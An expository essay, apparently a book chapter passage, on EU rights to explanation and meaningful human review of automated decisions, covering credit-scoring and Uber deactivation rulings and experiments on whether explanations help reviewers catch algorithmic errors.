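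The court had good reason to want a check, because the agency had sent CK a score that indicated very good credit, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

### What CK was entitled to learn

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court derived this from the Article 22(3) rights to express a view and to contest the decision, which people cannot fully use unless they first understand the reasons for the decision. According to the general argument about oversight, affected people can supply the relevant facts only after learning what counted in the decision, and the ruling made telling them a binding legal requirement.

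Article 22(3) also contains the right to human intervention, but the CJEU did not mention it at this point, so it did not settle what the agency's own reviewer must know. An informed objection will help that reviewer only if she can check whether the customer is right about the score.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. But a company can't use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. It must describe the process so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them.

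The agency must also explain the right calculation. If it produced the good score by weighting CK's data equally and the bad one in some other way, it has to explain how it produced the bad one. This requirement rules out the plausible but unfaithful explanations that Metikoš and van Domselaar describe.

The CJEU suggested that one suitable method would be to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose that the phone company accepts customers with at least 60 points and CK has 54. The agency tells her that she would have had 62 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she actually moved in four years ago, she can send proof and ask for a new score. If she did move last year, she can reply that she moved to care for her mother, which has no bearing on whether she will pay a phone bill. In either case, the employee who handles her objection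 knows which entry to check.

This method can also mislead. Suppose a longer stay at her address and an older bank account would each add four points, and she would need both to reach 60. The agency could truthfully tell her that neither change would have prevented the refusal, even though both together would have. The agency also chooses which changes to report, and it might pick her age, which she can neither change nor dispute. If it does not know the phone company's minimum score, it can explain her points but not the refusal, so each company has to explain its own part.

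### Trade secrets

Of the items on the expert's list, the agency most wanted to protect the formula. The CJEU held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian statute had, as a rule, excluded access that would endanger a business or trade secret. The GDPR does not allow this, because a member state may not decide in advance how the interests will be balanced.

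The same procedure applies to information about other people. A judge or regulator can examine that information without passing it on, which offers a way around the problem in Houston, where a teacher could verify her score only with the data behind all the other teachers' scores.

Under this procedure, someone outside the company can find out whether an explanation is true, which the judge who sentenced Loomis could not do. CK still has to trust that person's work, which requires expertise. The Vienna authority had accepted an explanation as complete even though it contradicted the refusal.

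Explaining a score by varying its inputs can itself reveal a secret. In a simple points system, the score is a weighted sum,

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a fact about the customer and each *w* is its weight. If the agency tells a customer how much her score would change if *x*₁ rose by one, it has told her *w*₁. One such statement for every factor gives her all the weights. A court therefore cannot order a full set of variations for a simple model and also keep the weights secret. In a more complex model, the effect of one change depends on the customer's other data, so a few statements reveal much less.

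Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) reports that appeal rulings in Dresden cited the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment in denying any right to learn how scoring criteria are weighted. The CJEU accepted that a company need not always disclose its full algorithm, but it required interests to be weighed case by case, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal. Two Dresden cases were pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in spring 2026.

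### The dispute over a right to explanation

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling also answered the main question in a dispute that had begun before the GDPR applied. In a 2017 article, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation gave people only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general, not a right to an explanation of a specific decision.

They relied on the non-binding status of recital 71 and on the wording that Article 15 shares with Articles 13 and 14. They inferred that Article 15 also covered only general information, since the other two articles apply before any decision exists.

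Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounted to a right to explanation, whatever it was called. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations differed so much. Someone who knows exactly how a fixed model treats every input, and which data about her it used, can work out why she received her score.

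The CJEU reached the same conclusion as Selbst and Powles, holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It used recital 71 to interpret the article and reasoned from the purpose of the information, much as they had. It did not infer the narrow reading from the shared wording of Articles 13 to 15.

However, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi correctly expected any such right to be narrow. They had warned that Article 22's conditions would exclude many decisions, and the right that the CJEU recognised depends on those conditions. Wachter and Mittelstadt later worked with Chris Russell on explanations of which change in a person's data would have led to a different result. The judges suggested a very similar method for CK.

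### The order to explain OQ's score

The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan. The bank said the score was only one consideration alongside factors such as income and debts, but according to PPC Land, the judges found that the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply. TeamBank used a scorecard made specially for a type of loan that attracted riskier borrowers, and based it on its own experience of defaults. The judges reasoned that a score made for this purpose must carry substantial weight.

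Like the Houston judge, they looked at how the institution had organized its work rather than trying to reconstruct one employee's thinking. The evidence is less conclusive than the Houston documents, because a bank might pay for a special score, give it substantial weight and still approve many people who score badly. But OQ could not have obtained better evidence herself.

Under the judgment, SCHUFA has to explain:

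- which of OQ's data it used, and whether her neighbourhood affected the score;
- why those data help to predict whether someone will repay;
- which factors influenced her score most, in order;
- how changes in individual data would alter the score;
- why 85.96 per cent counted as a significantly increased to high risk.

SCHUFA may keep its formulas, the exact weights and the make-up of its comparison groups secret. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), summarising the court's press release, notes that abstract or general information is not enough. SCHUFA had pointed out that borrowers of this type generally default more often, but this applied equally to every other applicant. If OQ learns instead that a recent move lowered her score most, she can correct or dispute that information.

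The court directed its order to Hesse's data protection commissioner, not to SCHUFA itself. The commissioner, who had accepted SCHUFA's answers in 2020, had to take action against the agency but could choose the measure. The court also allowed an appeal.

By then, SCHUFA's argument for secrecy had become harder to defend, because in April 2025 it had announced a new score that people could calculate themselves, based on 12 criteria with published points instead of more than 250 possible factors. The judges saw no convincing reason to keep hiding how the old score worked. If lenders accept the new score, other agencies will also find it harder to argue that they need secret scores to do business.

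German legislators have replaced the doubtful legal basis for scoring. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring, which applies from November 2026 and includes transparency requirements. Before the section was enacted, PayTechLaw was unsure whether it would satisfy EU law. If it does, agencies will have less reason to deny that they make decisions, because the statute will allow them to make them as long as they provide the safeguards.

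### A refusal within one minute

In October 2023 an intermediary tried to arrange an electricity and gas contract for an Austrian man with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute, he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier told him to address questions to the credit agency KSV1870. But KSV1870 stated in its privacy notice that only its business partners made the assessment, and the supplier did not mention automated decisions in its own notice. The man complained about both companies, represented by the privacy organisation noyb. noyb announced the result in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025).

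Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), found that no human could have checked the application, looked up the score, made a decision and written the message in one minute. The supplier had argued that it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have people assess them all. KSV1870 described its score as a simple recommendation. The authority held that KSV1870 had violated Article 22 by calculating the score and passing it on. It dismissed the Article 22 complaint against the supplier, but found that both companies had failed to give the man the information he was entitled to.

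It gave both companies four weeks to explain which data went into the score, which mathematical and statistical principles applied, how much each item mattered and how the score could affect a contract. An average person had to be able to understand the explanation. An energy supplier that buys scores must therefore learn enough to explain them. Its employees could use the same information when a customer asks them to reconsider a refusal.

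The Datenschutzbehörde also prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about this man for use in automated decisions unless he consents. That order does not protect KSV1870's other data subjects, who would have to complain themselves.

People did review his case, but too late to help him. The supplier offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, almost three months after the refusal, by which time he had already signed a less favourable one elsewhere. KSV1870 later rechecked his score by hand and gave him a better one, after he had threatened to sue over wrong or incomplete data. The supplier still maintained that he had suffered no disadvantage, since he had found another contract.

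### Proof of a particular decision

The man had a refusal email to show the authority. A ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has made the task harder for people without such evidence. In that case, a mail-order company looked up a customer's score with a credit agency in April 2019, and the customer later asked the agency to explain the logic behind the score. A lower court supported him because the company could automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice to people with poor scores.

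In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established whether the company had made any such decision about this customer or how it had affected him. The right to an explanation applies only if the score played a decisive part in a particular decision, and the mere possibility of such a decision is not enough.

This is a natural reading of the SCHUFA ruling, under which the outcome depends on how the buyer uses the score. But it works badly for customers who never learn of a refusal. An online shop can leave out the option to pay by instalments, and the customer will not know that anyone has judged her credit. The reading also means people cannot use this right to find out how a score affects them until it has already put them at a disadvantage.

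Even a successful request for an explanation may take years. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled in May 2025 on a complaint from December 2018 about a credit agency's explanations. An explanation that arrives after six years is too late for the original contract, but it may still help the person correct an error before the next application.

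### The solar firm's credit checks

Some duties to inform customers about a credit check apply even without an automated decision. PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits* describes a case in which a Berlin company that sold and leased solar systems was held to such duties. The company financed its customers for up to 25 years. An internal review department assessed them under written guidelines, using their SCHUFA scores and other facts such as home ownership and the technical feasibility of the installation.

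In May 2024 the company rejected a man because of his score before a technician had visited his house. The company had promised in its privacy notice to check his credit only after giving him a preliminary plan of the solar panels. The form he signed mentioned a credit report, but not that the company would obtain it so early. He complained to Berlin's data protection commissioner, who issued a warning, and the company went to court.

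The Berlin Administrative Court upheld the warning on 28 May 2026. It accepted that a company might sensibly check a customer's credit before paying for a site visit. But this company had previously checked afterwards, so an early check was not indispensable to the contract. The company might have relied on its legitimate business interests instead, but it had not told the man what they were. He also could not reasonably have expected the check at that stage, because the notice told him the opposite.

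The company could not use its review department to justify the check, because the case depended on the check's legal basis and on what the customer had been led to expect. The ruling gives customers a right to accurate information about when and why a company will obtain a score, but not about why SCHUFA scored them as it did. For that, they still depend on Article 22 and the proof it requires.

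## Uber drivers removed by software

Uber drivers also needed proof, because the company said its staff had made the decisions to remove them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found no evidence that the staff had done much more than approve what the software flagged as suspicious, and it ordered Uber to explain the automated part of the decisions. Uber responded with more information about its staff. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company nearly 825 million euros over suspensions and removals in which, according to the authority, no human had taken part.

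When Uber "deactivates" a driver's account, temporarily or permanently, the driver can't take trips through its app. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so complaints from British, Portuguese and French drivers went to Dutch judges or the Dutch regulator.

### Two rulings from the same court in 2021

Five British drivers and one Dutch driver told the District Court of Amsterdam that Uber had deactivated them because its technology had wrongly linked them to fraud. Uber did not appear. When a defendant does not appear, a Dutch court normally grants the claim without testing the evidence, unless the claim looks unlawful or unfounded. In a default judgment that Zwenneblog (2022) dates to 24 February 2021, the court declared that the decisions were based solely on automated processing. It also annulled the decisions and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers (UK Human Rights Blog,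 *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber asked the court to set the judgment aside, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity* (2021).

On 11 March the same court reached the opposite result in a case that four other drivers had brought, and this time Uber defended itself. It said that its Operational Risk team used software to detect possible fraud, but that it deactivated a driver only after two employees on the team had agreed (WageIndicator's *March 2021*). The drivers did not contest this description, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). The court concluded that the decisions were not solely automated and refused the drivers any information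 about the algorithm.

The court accepted the drivers' account in February and Uber's in March, each time because the other side did not dispute it. Neither judgment tested what the employees did. Gellert and colleagues nevertheless considered the March case "clear-cut" because a whole team had taken the decisions. That conclusion followed naturally from Uber's description, but the number of people involved does not show how much any of them contributed.

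The court also ruled in March on Ola, a company with a similar app. Ola's software automatically imposed a financial penalty on a driver for any trip it classed as invalid. The court held that these penalties affected drivers significantly, and ordered Ola to disclose the main assessment criteria and their role in the decision so that drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any European court had recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR. A driver removed from Uber could not demand an explanation, despite losing access to all future trips, because Uber said that two people had looked at the case.

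### The risk team in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023, two against Uber and one against Ola. In the case about the four deactivated drivers, Uber described its procedure in more detail. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two risk team members in Krakow, Poland, then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information, and to confirm or rule out fraud.

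If the team worked this way, its part in the decisions was meaningful. The appeal court was not satisfied that it did. For three of the four drivers it found that the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) quotes the judgment. Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group, had supported the drivers together with their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). The court had looked for several kinds of evidence and found them missing:

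- **The employees' competence.** Uber had not made clear what qualifications and level of knowledge the employees had.
- **Their influence on these decisions.** Uber did not explain how the employees' work had affected the outcome for each driver.
- **Contact with the drivers.** The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. Uber's messages to them did not specify what they had done wrong.
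- **Results in other cases.** Uber offered no examples or figures of drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of the conversation (WageIndicator's *April 2023*).

Contact with the driver matters because office staff cannot detect some errors from the records alone. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking long detours to inflate fares. An employee in Krakow can check the recorded route and will find that it was too long, but the driver may know that the police had closed a bridge that evening. If nobody asks him, even a conscientious employee who follows every protocol can confirm the mistake.

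If figures on other cases showed that the team had cleared some drivers, that would be evidence that it was free to overrule the software, unlike some advisers in the Polish job centres.

Uber's rule that two people had to agree doesn't by itself show how well drivers were protected, because people can follow it without reviewing cases independently. Suppose each employee, working separately, would catch half of the software's wrong accusations. A quarter of the wrongly accused drivers would lose their accounts, because one objection is enough to save them. If the second employee simply follows the first, half would lose their accounts, and if both trust the software, all of them would.

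The third driver lost his case. Uber had told him which behaviour led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that it had interviewed him beforehand. The court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible. An interview is good evidence that staff had information from outside the software, but weaker evidence that they used it, since an interviewer can confirm the software's flag regardless of what the driver says. The court did not require Uber to show that the interview could have changed the outcome.

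Overall, though, the Amsterdam court in practice placed the burden on Uber, which had the evidence. It expected the company to support its account of what its staff had done, who had worked in another country, out of the drivers' sight. Canadian judges, by contrast, presume that a visa officer has considered the whole file unless the applicant proves otherwise.

### Why the finding opened the right to information

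The appeal court read Article 15 of the GDPR narrowly, holding that the right to meaningful information about the logic involved exists only for solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The effect was easy to show, because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts and cut off their income. The court also noted that the accusations could affect their taxi licences, and that Uber had warned one driver it might notify the police. The three drivers' right to information about the software therefore depended on whether the employees in Krakow had played a real part in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that they had, so both Article 22 and the right to information applied.

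Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this reading, arguing that the words "at least" in Article 15 leave room for a wider right in the Dutch, English and French texts. Austria's data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. That approach has probably lost support since the Austrian Supreme Administrative Court's stricter ruling of June 2026.

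Under the narrow reading, the interview removed the third driver's right to ask how the software worked, even though he had as much need as the other three to know if ERAF had calculated his routes incorrectly. The CJEU's later SCHUFA ruling may help drivers in his position, because *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) interprets it as covering a decision based decisively on an automated result, even if the responsible person had real power to decide.

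The court required Uber to tell the successful drivers which factors it had taken into account and "their respective weighting at an aggregate level", in enough detail for them to understand the reasons for the decision. The CJEU required something similar two years later in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

Uber objected that the information would reveal trade secrets and help dishonest drivers evade its checks. The concern about evasion is reasonable, because if a driver learned that the software flags any trip more than 30 per cent longer than the recommended route, he could keep his detours to 29 per cent. But Uber could tell him that route length had counted most against him and identify the flagged trips without revealing the threshold. The court ruled that refusing to disclose anything was disproportionate, and Metikoš explains that the court considered partial disclosure enough to protect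 the companies' secrets.

The other two judgments concerned decisions in which the companies had not shown that people played a meaningful part, such as how Uber set fares and matched drivers with passengers, and how Ola calculated "fraud probability scores". The District Court had held in 2021 that matching drivers with passengers did not affect Uber's drivers significantly enough. The appeal court considered the cumulative effect, reasoning that Uber's pricing system made successive decisions on every trip, each with financial consequences, and that together they determined what a driver could earn. Fares that differ by a few cents can therefore fall under Article 22 if the software sets thousands of them for the same person.

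Stichting WIE International, a foundation linked to the campaign, has since taken up this point on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In the summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, it argues that Uber's automated pay and allocation of trips break Article 22. Economists it hired estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. This estimate is preliminary and comes from one side of the case. The claim does not concern deactivations.

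### A penalty of 584,000 euros

On 5 October 2023 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Uber had not given two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, what the appeal court had ordered. The penalty was 4,000 euros a day with no upper limit, and it had reached 584,000 euros, equivalent to 146 days.

According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had provided new information only about the human review that followed the software's flag. It had not disclosed the profiling, the factors or the logic of the automated part. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated, a claim the appeal court had already rejected. ADCU is the drivers' own union, but it quotes the judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, who refused to cap the penalty and wrote that Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and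 revenue model".

Information about the staff's review is of some use to a driver, who might learn that nobody had looked at his messages to a passenger. But he can't learn from it which trips the software flagged as suspicious or why. Uber was still citing its staff's involvement instead of giving an explanation six months after a court had found that involvement symbolic.

### The fine of 824,990,000 euros

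The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated a different set of complaints. In 2020 the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers in France. The number of drivers complaining grew to 171. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads such cases. Uber's is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority took over and worked with the CNIL. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

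The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision's two findings. Uber broke Article 22 by taking fully automated decisions about drivers, and Article 13 by not informing them sufficiently about automated decision-making. Uber has since stopped both violations. The published summary does not divide the fine between the two findings (PPC Land, 2026).

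According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the automated deactivations were temporary ones for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Krakow case, by contrast, concerned permanent removals for fraud, and Uber said its staff had taken part in those decisions. Because the authority found no human involvement, companies can't learn from the fine how much would be enough.

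A company that suspects fraud has an obvious reason to block the account at once and investigate later. But a driver who pays weekly rent for his car may be in serious difficulty before anyone reviews the case. The authority treated even a temporary suspension as a significant decision because the driver earns nothing from Uber while it lasts. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. On that view, an automated suspension isn't a harmless preliminary step, even if an employee will review the case before any permanent removal.

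Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently remove those drivers without human review. It also disputed the finding on ratings, saying it had never automated permanent deactivations. It argued that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings in 2021.

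That figure covers one year of the five and leaves out everyone Uber suspended over suspected fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many people the violations affected. But it makes the dispute about permanent removals easier to resolve. If an employee decided each of those 126 cases, Uber should be able to name the employee and give the date and reasons for each decision. If it can't, the authority's version is more likely to be right.

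The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the number of drivers. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The authority put Uber's turnover for 2025 at about 44.5 billion euros, so the limit was about 1.78 billion, and the fine came to 1.85 per cent of turnover. Reuters described the fine as the second-largest so far under the GDPR. The same authority had already fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for not informing drivers properly, and 290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

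Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. A court could still reduce or annul the fine. The finding that permanent removals over ratings were automated is a matter of factual dispute, and Uber may still produce evidence on it. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io, which had helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

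### The Dutch guidance and the records it calls for

The Dutch authority has also been writing guidance on the two issues that the Uber cases raised. In March 2025 it opened a consultation on what makes human intervention meaningful. It argued in its draft that the people who assess an algorithm's result must have real authority to overrule it and must use that authority when the case calls for it. In April 2026 it opened a second consultation on the right to an explanation. That draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure.

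PPC Land described both texts as drafts in August 2026 and reported no final version of either. They are evidence of how the authority interprets the GDPR, but even final guidance would not bind a court. In a survey the authority published in April 2026, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could demand a human's involvement, so they would be unlikely to ask for it.

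The requirement that reviewers use their authority is the hardest to prove, because an employment contract or a protocol can show only that they had it. The gaps in Uber's evidence and the authority's drafts together point to the records that a company would need. For each suspension or removal, it would have to record:

- which rule or score raised the suspicion, which data it used, and whether software or a person blocked the account;
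- who reviewed the case, what training that person had, and whether they could reverse the result without a manager's approval;
- what the reviewer examined apart from the flag, and for how long;
- when the company told the person about the accusation, what the person replied, and how the reviewer dealt with the reply;
- the reviewer's own reasons, written before a second reviewer's conclusion was visible if two people had to agree;
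- the factors and their approximate weight, in the form in which the company gave them to the person.

For the procedure as a whole, it would also need the number of people the software flagged, the number the reviewers contacted and the number they cleared, and any instructions or targets that might discourage reviewers from clearing people.

Records of how long each review takes can cause harm, because a manager may use them to demand faster work. Detailed reasons are easy to fake, since a language model can write a different paragraph for every driver. Records of phone calls, messages and reversed decisions are harder to invent, and the people involved can confirm them.

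The share of drivers whom reviewers clear is also easy to misread. If the software flags 1,000 drivers and the reviewers correctly clear 20, either the software is very accurate or the reviewers rarely question it. To find out, the company could ask experienced investigators to reopen 100 of the 980 confirmed cases, chosen at random, and speak to the driver in each case. If they find two mistakes, there are probably about 20 among all the confirmed cases, so the reviewers caught about half of the wrong flags. If they find 15, there are probably about 147, so the reviewers caught only about 12 per cent of the wrong flags.

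## Experiments on explanations and human reviewers

A company that wants to know how many mistakes its reviewers miss has to reopen and investigate old cases. Researchers can measure missed mistakes faster by showing people a program's advice on questions with known answers. Such experiments can test an assumption behind the legal argument for disclosure, that reviewers catch more of the program's errors when they receive an explanation.

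A fair test gives two groups the same advice but gives only one group an explanation. The researchers then have to count separately how often people reject wrong advice (*d* in the earlier error calculation) and how often they reject right advice (*f*). Overall accuracy can mislead, because if the software is usually right, people become more accurate simply by agreeing with it more often.

### Studies from 2019 to 2024

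In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict how risky it would be to release American defendants before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that people who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. According to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, participants also could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm were. The score came without an explanation, so the study did not test whether one would have helped.

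*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the weight the model gave each feature of an apartment, while others saw only its predicted price. People who saw a simple model's weights were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload, since people who study the weights have less attention left for the apartment.

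*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, such as questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, so each could in theory correct the other's mistakes. Explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues varied when people saw an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the AI's help. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

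Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations do help under some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 731 people in five studies solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On a hard maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's answer quick to check. An explanation that took as much work as solving the maze helped little. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. This fits Galetta and Hofmann's view that officials may sensibly accept an output if checking it would take hours.

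Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. But where people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. Many experiments also give people and software the same information, whereas a real reviewer may be able to learn more by phoning the applicant.

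### Explanations written by language models

Many earlier explanations were highlighted words or numerical weights. Language models can now write a paragraph of reasons, which is closer to what an office might give its reviewers.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested such explanations with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged from photographs and technical data whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Other groups also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the data, or both.

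| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

All four groups did worse than the model alone, which would have scored 75 per cent. Explanations significantly improved people's decisions, but only by making them follow right advice more often, not by making them better at rejecting wrong advice. Across the whole experiment, people who overrode the model were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

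An explanation that mainly makes people agree with the software is useful only if the software is usually right. People who saw the full display rejected about ten fewer of every hundred right answers than people who saw only the verdict, but they also rejected eight fewer of every hundred wrong ones. If people reacted the same way to software that was wrong more than about 53 per cent of the time, the full display would leave more errors than the verdict alone. Airline passenger screening was above that threshold, with about five out of six matches wrong.

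Unexpectedly, people trusted the advice more when the separate verdicts from the photographs and the data agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the verdicts disagreed, people did not become more careful. A reviewer may therefore take two matching scores for independent confirmation.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a task where explanations did help people catch errors. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. People who saw only the model's answer corrected 27.5 per cent of its mistakes. Those who also saw its written explanation corrected 47.5 per cent, and followed its right answers 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5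 per cent for the first group. With the explanations, people answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone. Explanations by human experts helped less, and showing the probability the model assigned to each option did not improve accuracy.

The results were different for visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing shape in a pattern. Cohen and colleagues tested 100 people, again with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw probabilities, though chance could account for that difference. In a smaller study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged but made people more confident.

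Readers can check each step of an explanation of an LSAT question against the text, but a description of how shapes change from one panel to the next is harder to check. That would fit the maze experiments, but the LSAT and puzzle results aren't directly comparable because the puzzle explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The LSAT study also had only 20 people in each group, so its large effect needs to be replicated.

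If the ease of checking does explain the difference, legal explanations will be more useful to officials when they give reasons that can be checked. An official who reads "savings exceed the limit" can look at the bank statement, but one who reads that an applicant resembles people who failed to repay their loans has nothing to compare that with, however clearly the explanation is worded.

Reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between explanations. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, after planting errors in some of the solutions. People preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. The preferred formats also led people to judge more correct solutions to be wrong.

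*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. People who read a log of the steps missed small errors with serious consequences. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

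### Recruiters and lenders

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, the centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany whose work involves making decisions about applicants.

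The applicants were 528 members of the public. They added up numbers for five minutes to represent performance in a job. They also received money in a game and chose how much to return, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers trained software to predict these results. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A discriminatory version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

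Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more money if the applicants performed well. About a third of the professionals had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the discriminatory one. The software graded both applicants and showed how each characteristic affected the grade, for example with plus signs next to "male" and minus signs next to "female". The researchers warned people who had the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

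The professionals followed the discriminatory software as readily as the fair software. Those without software preferred women and Germans. With the fair software, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the discriminatory software, the professionals favoured men over women and discriminated against Italians.

The software influenced reviewers even though they followed it only loosely. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Software can therefore lead to discrimination even when reviewers often disagree with it. If software favoured the man by that much in 1,000 choices between an equally good man and woman, 550 men and 450 women would get the job.

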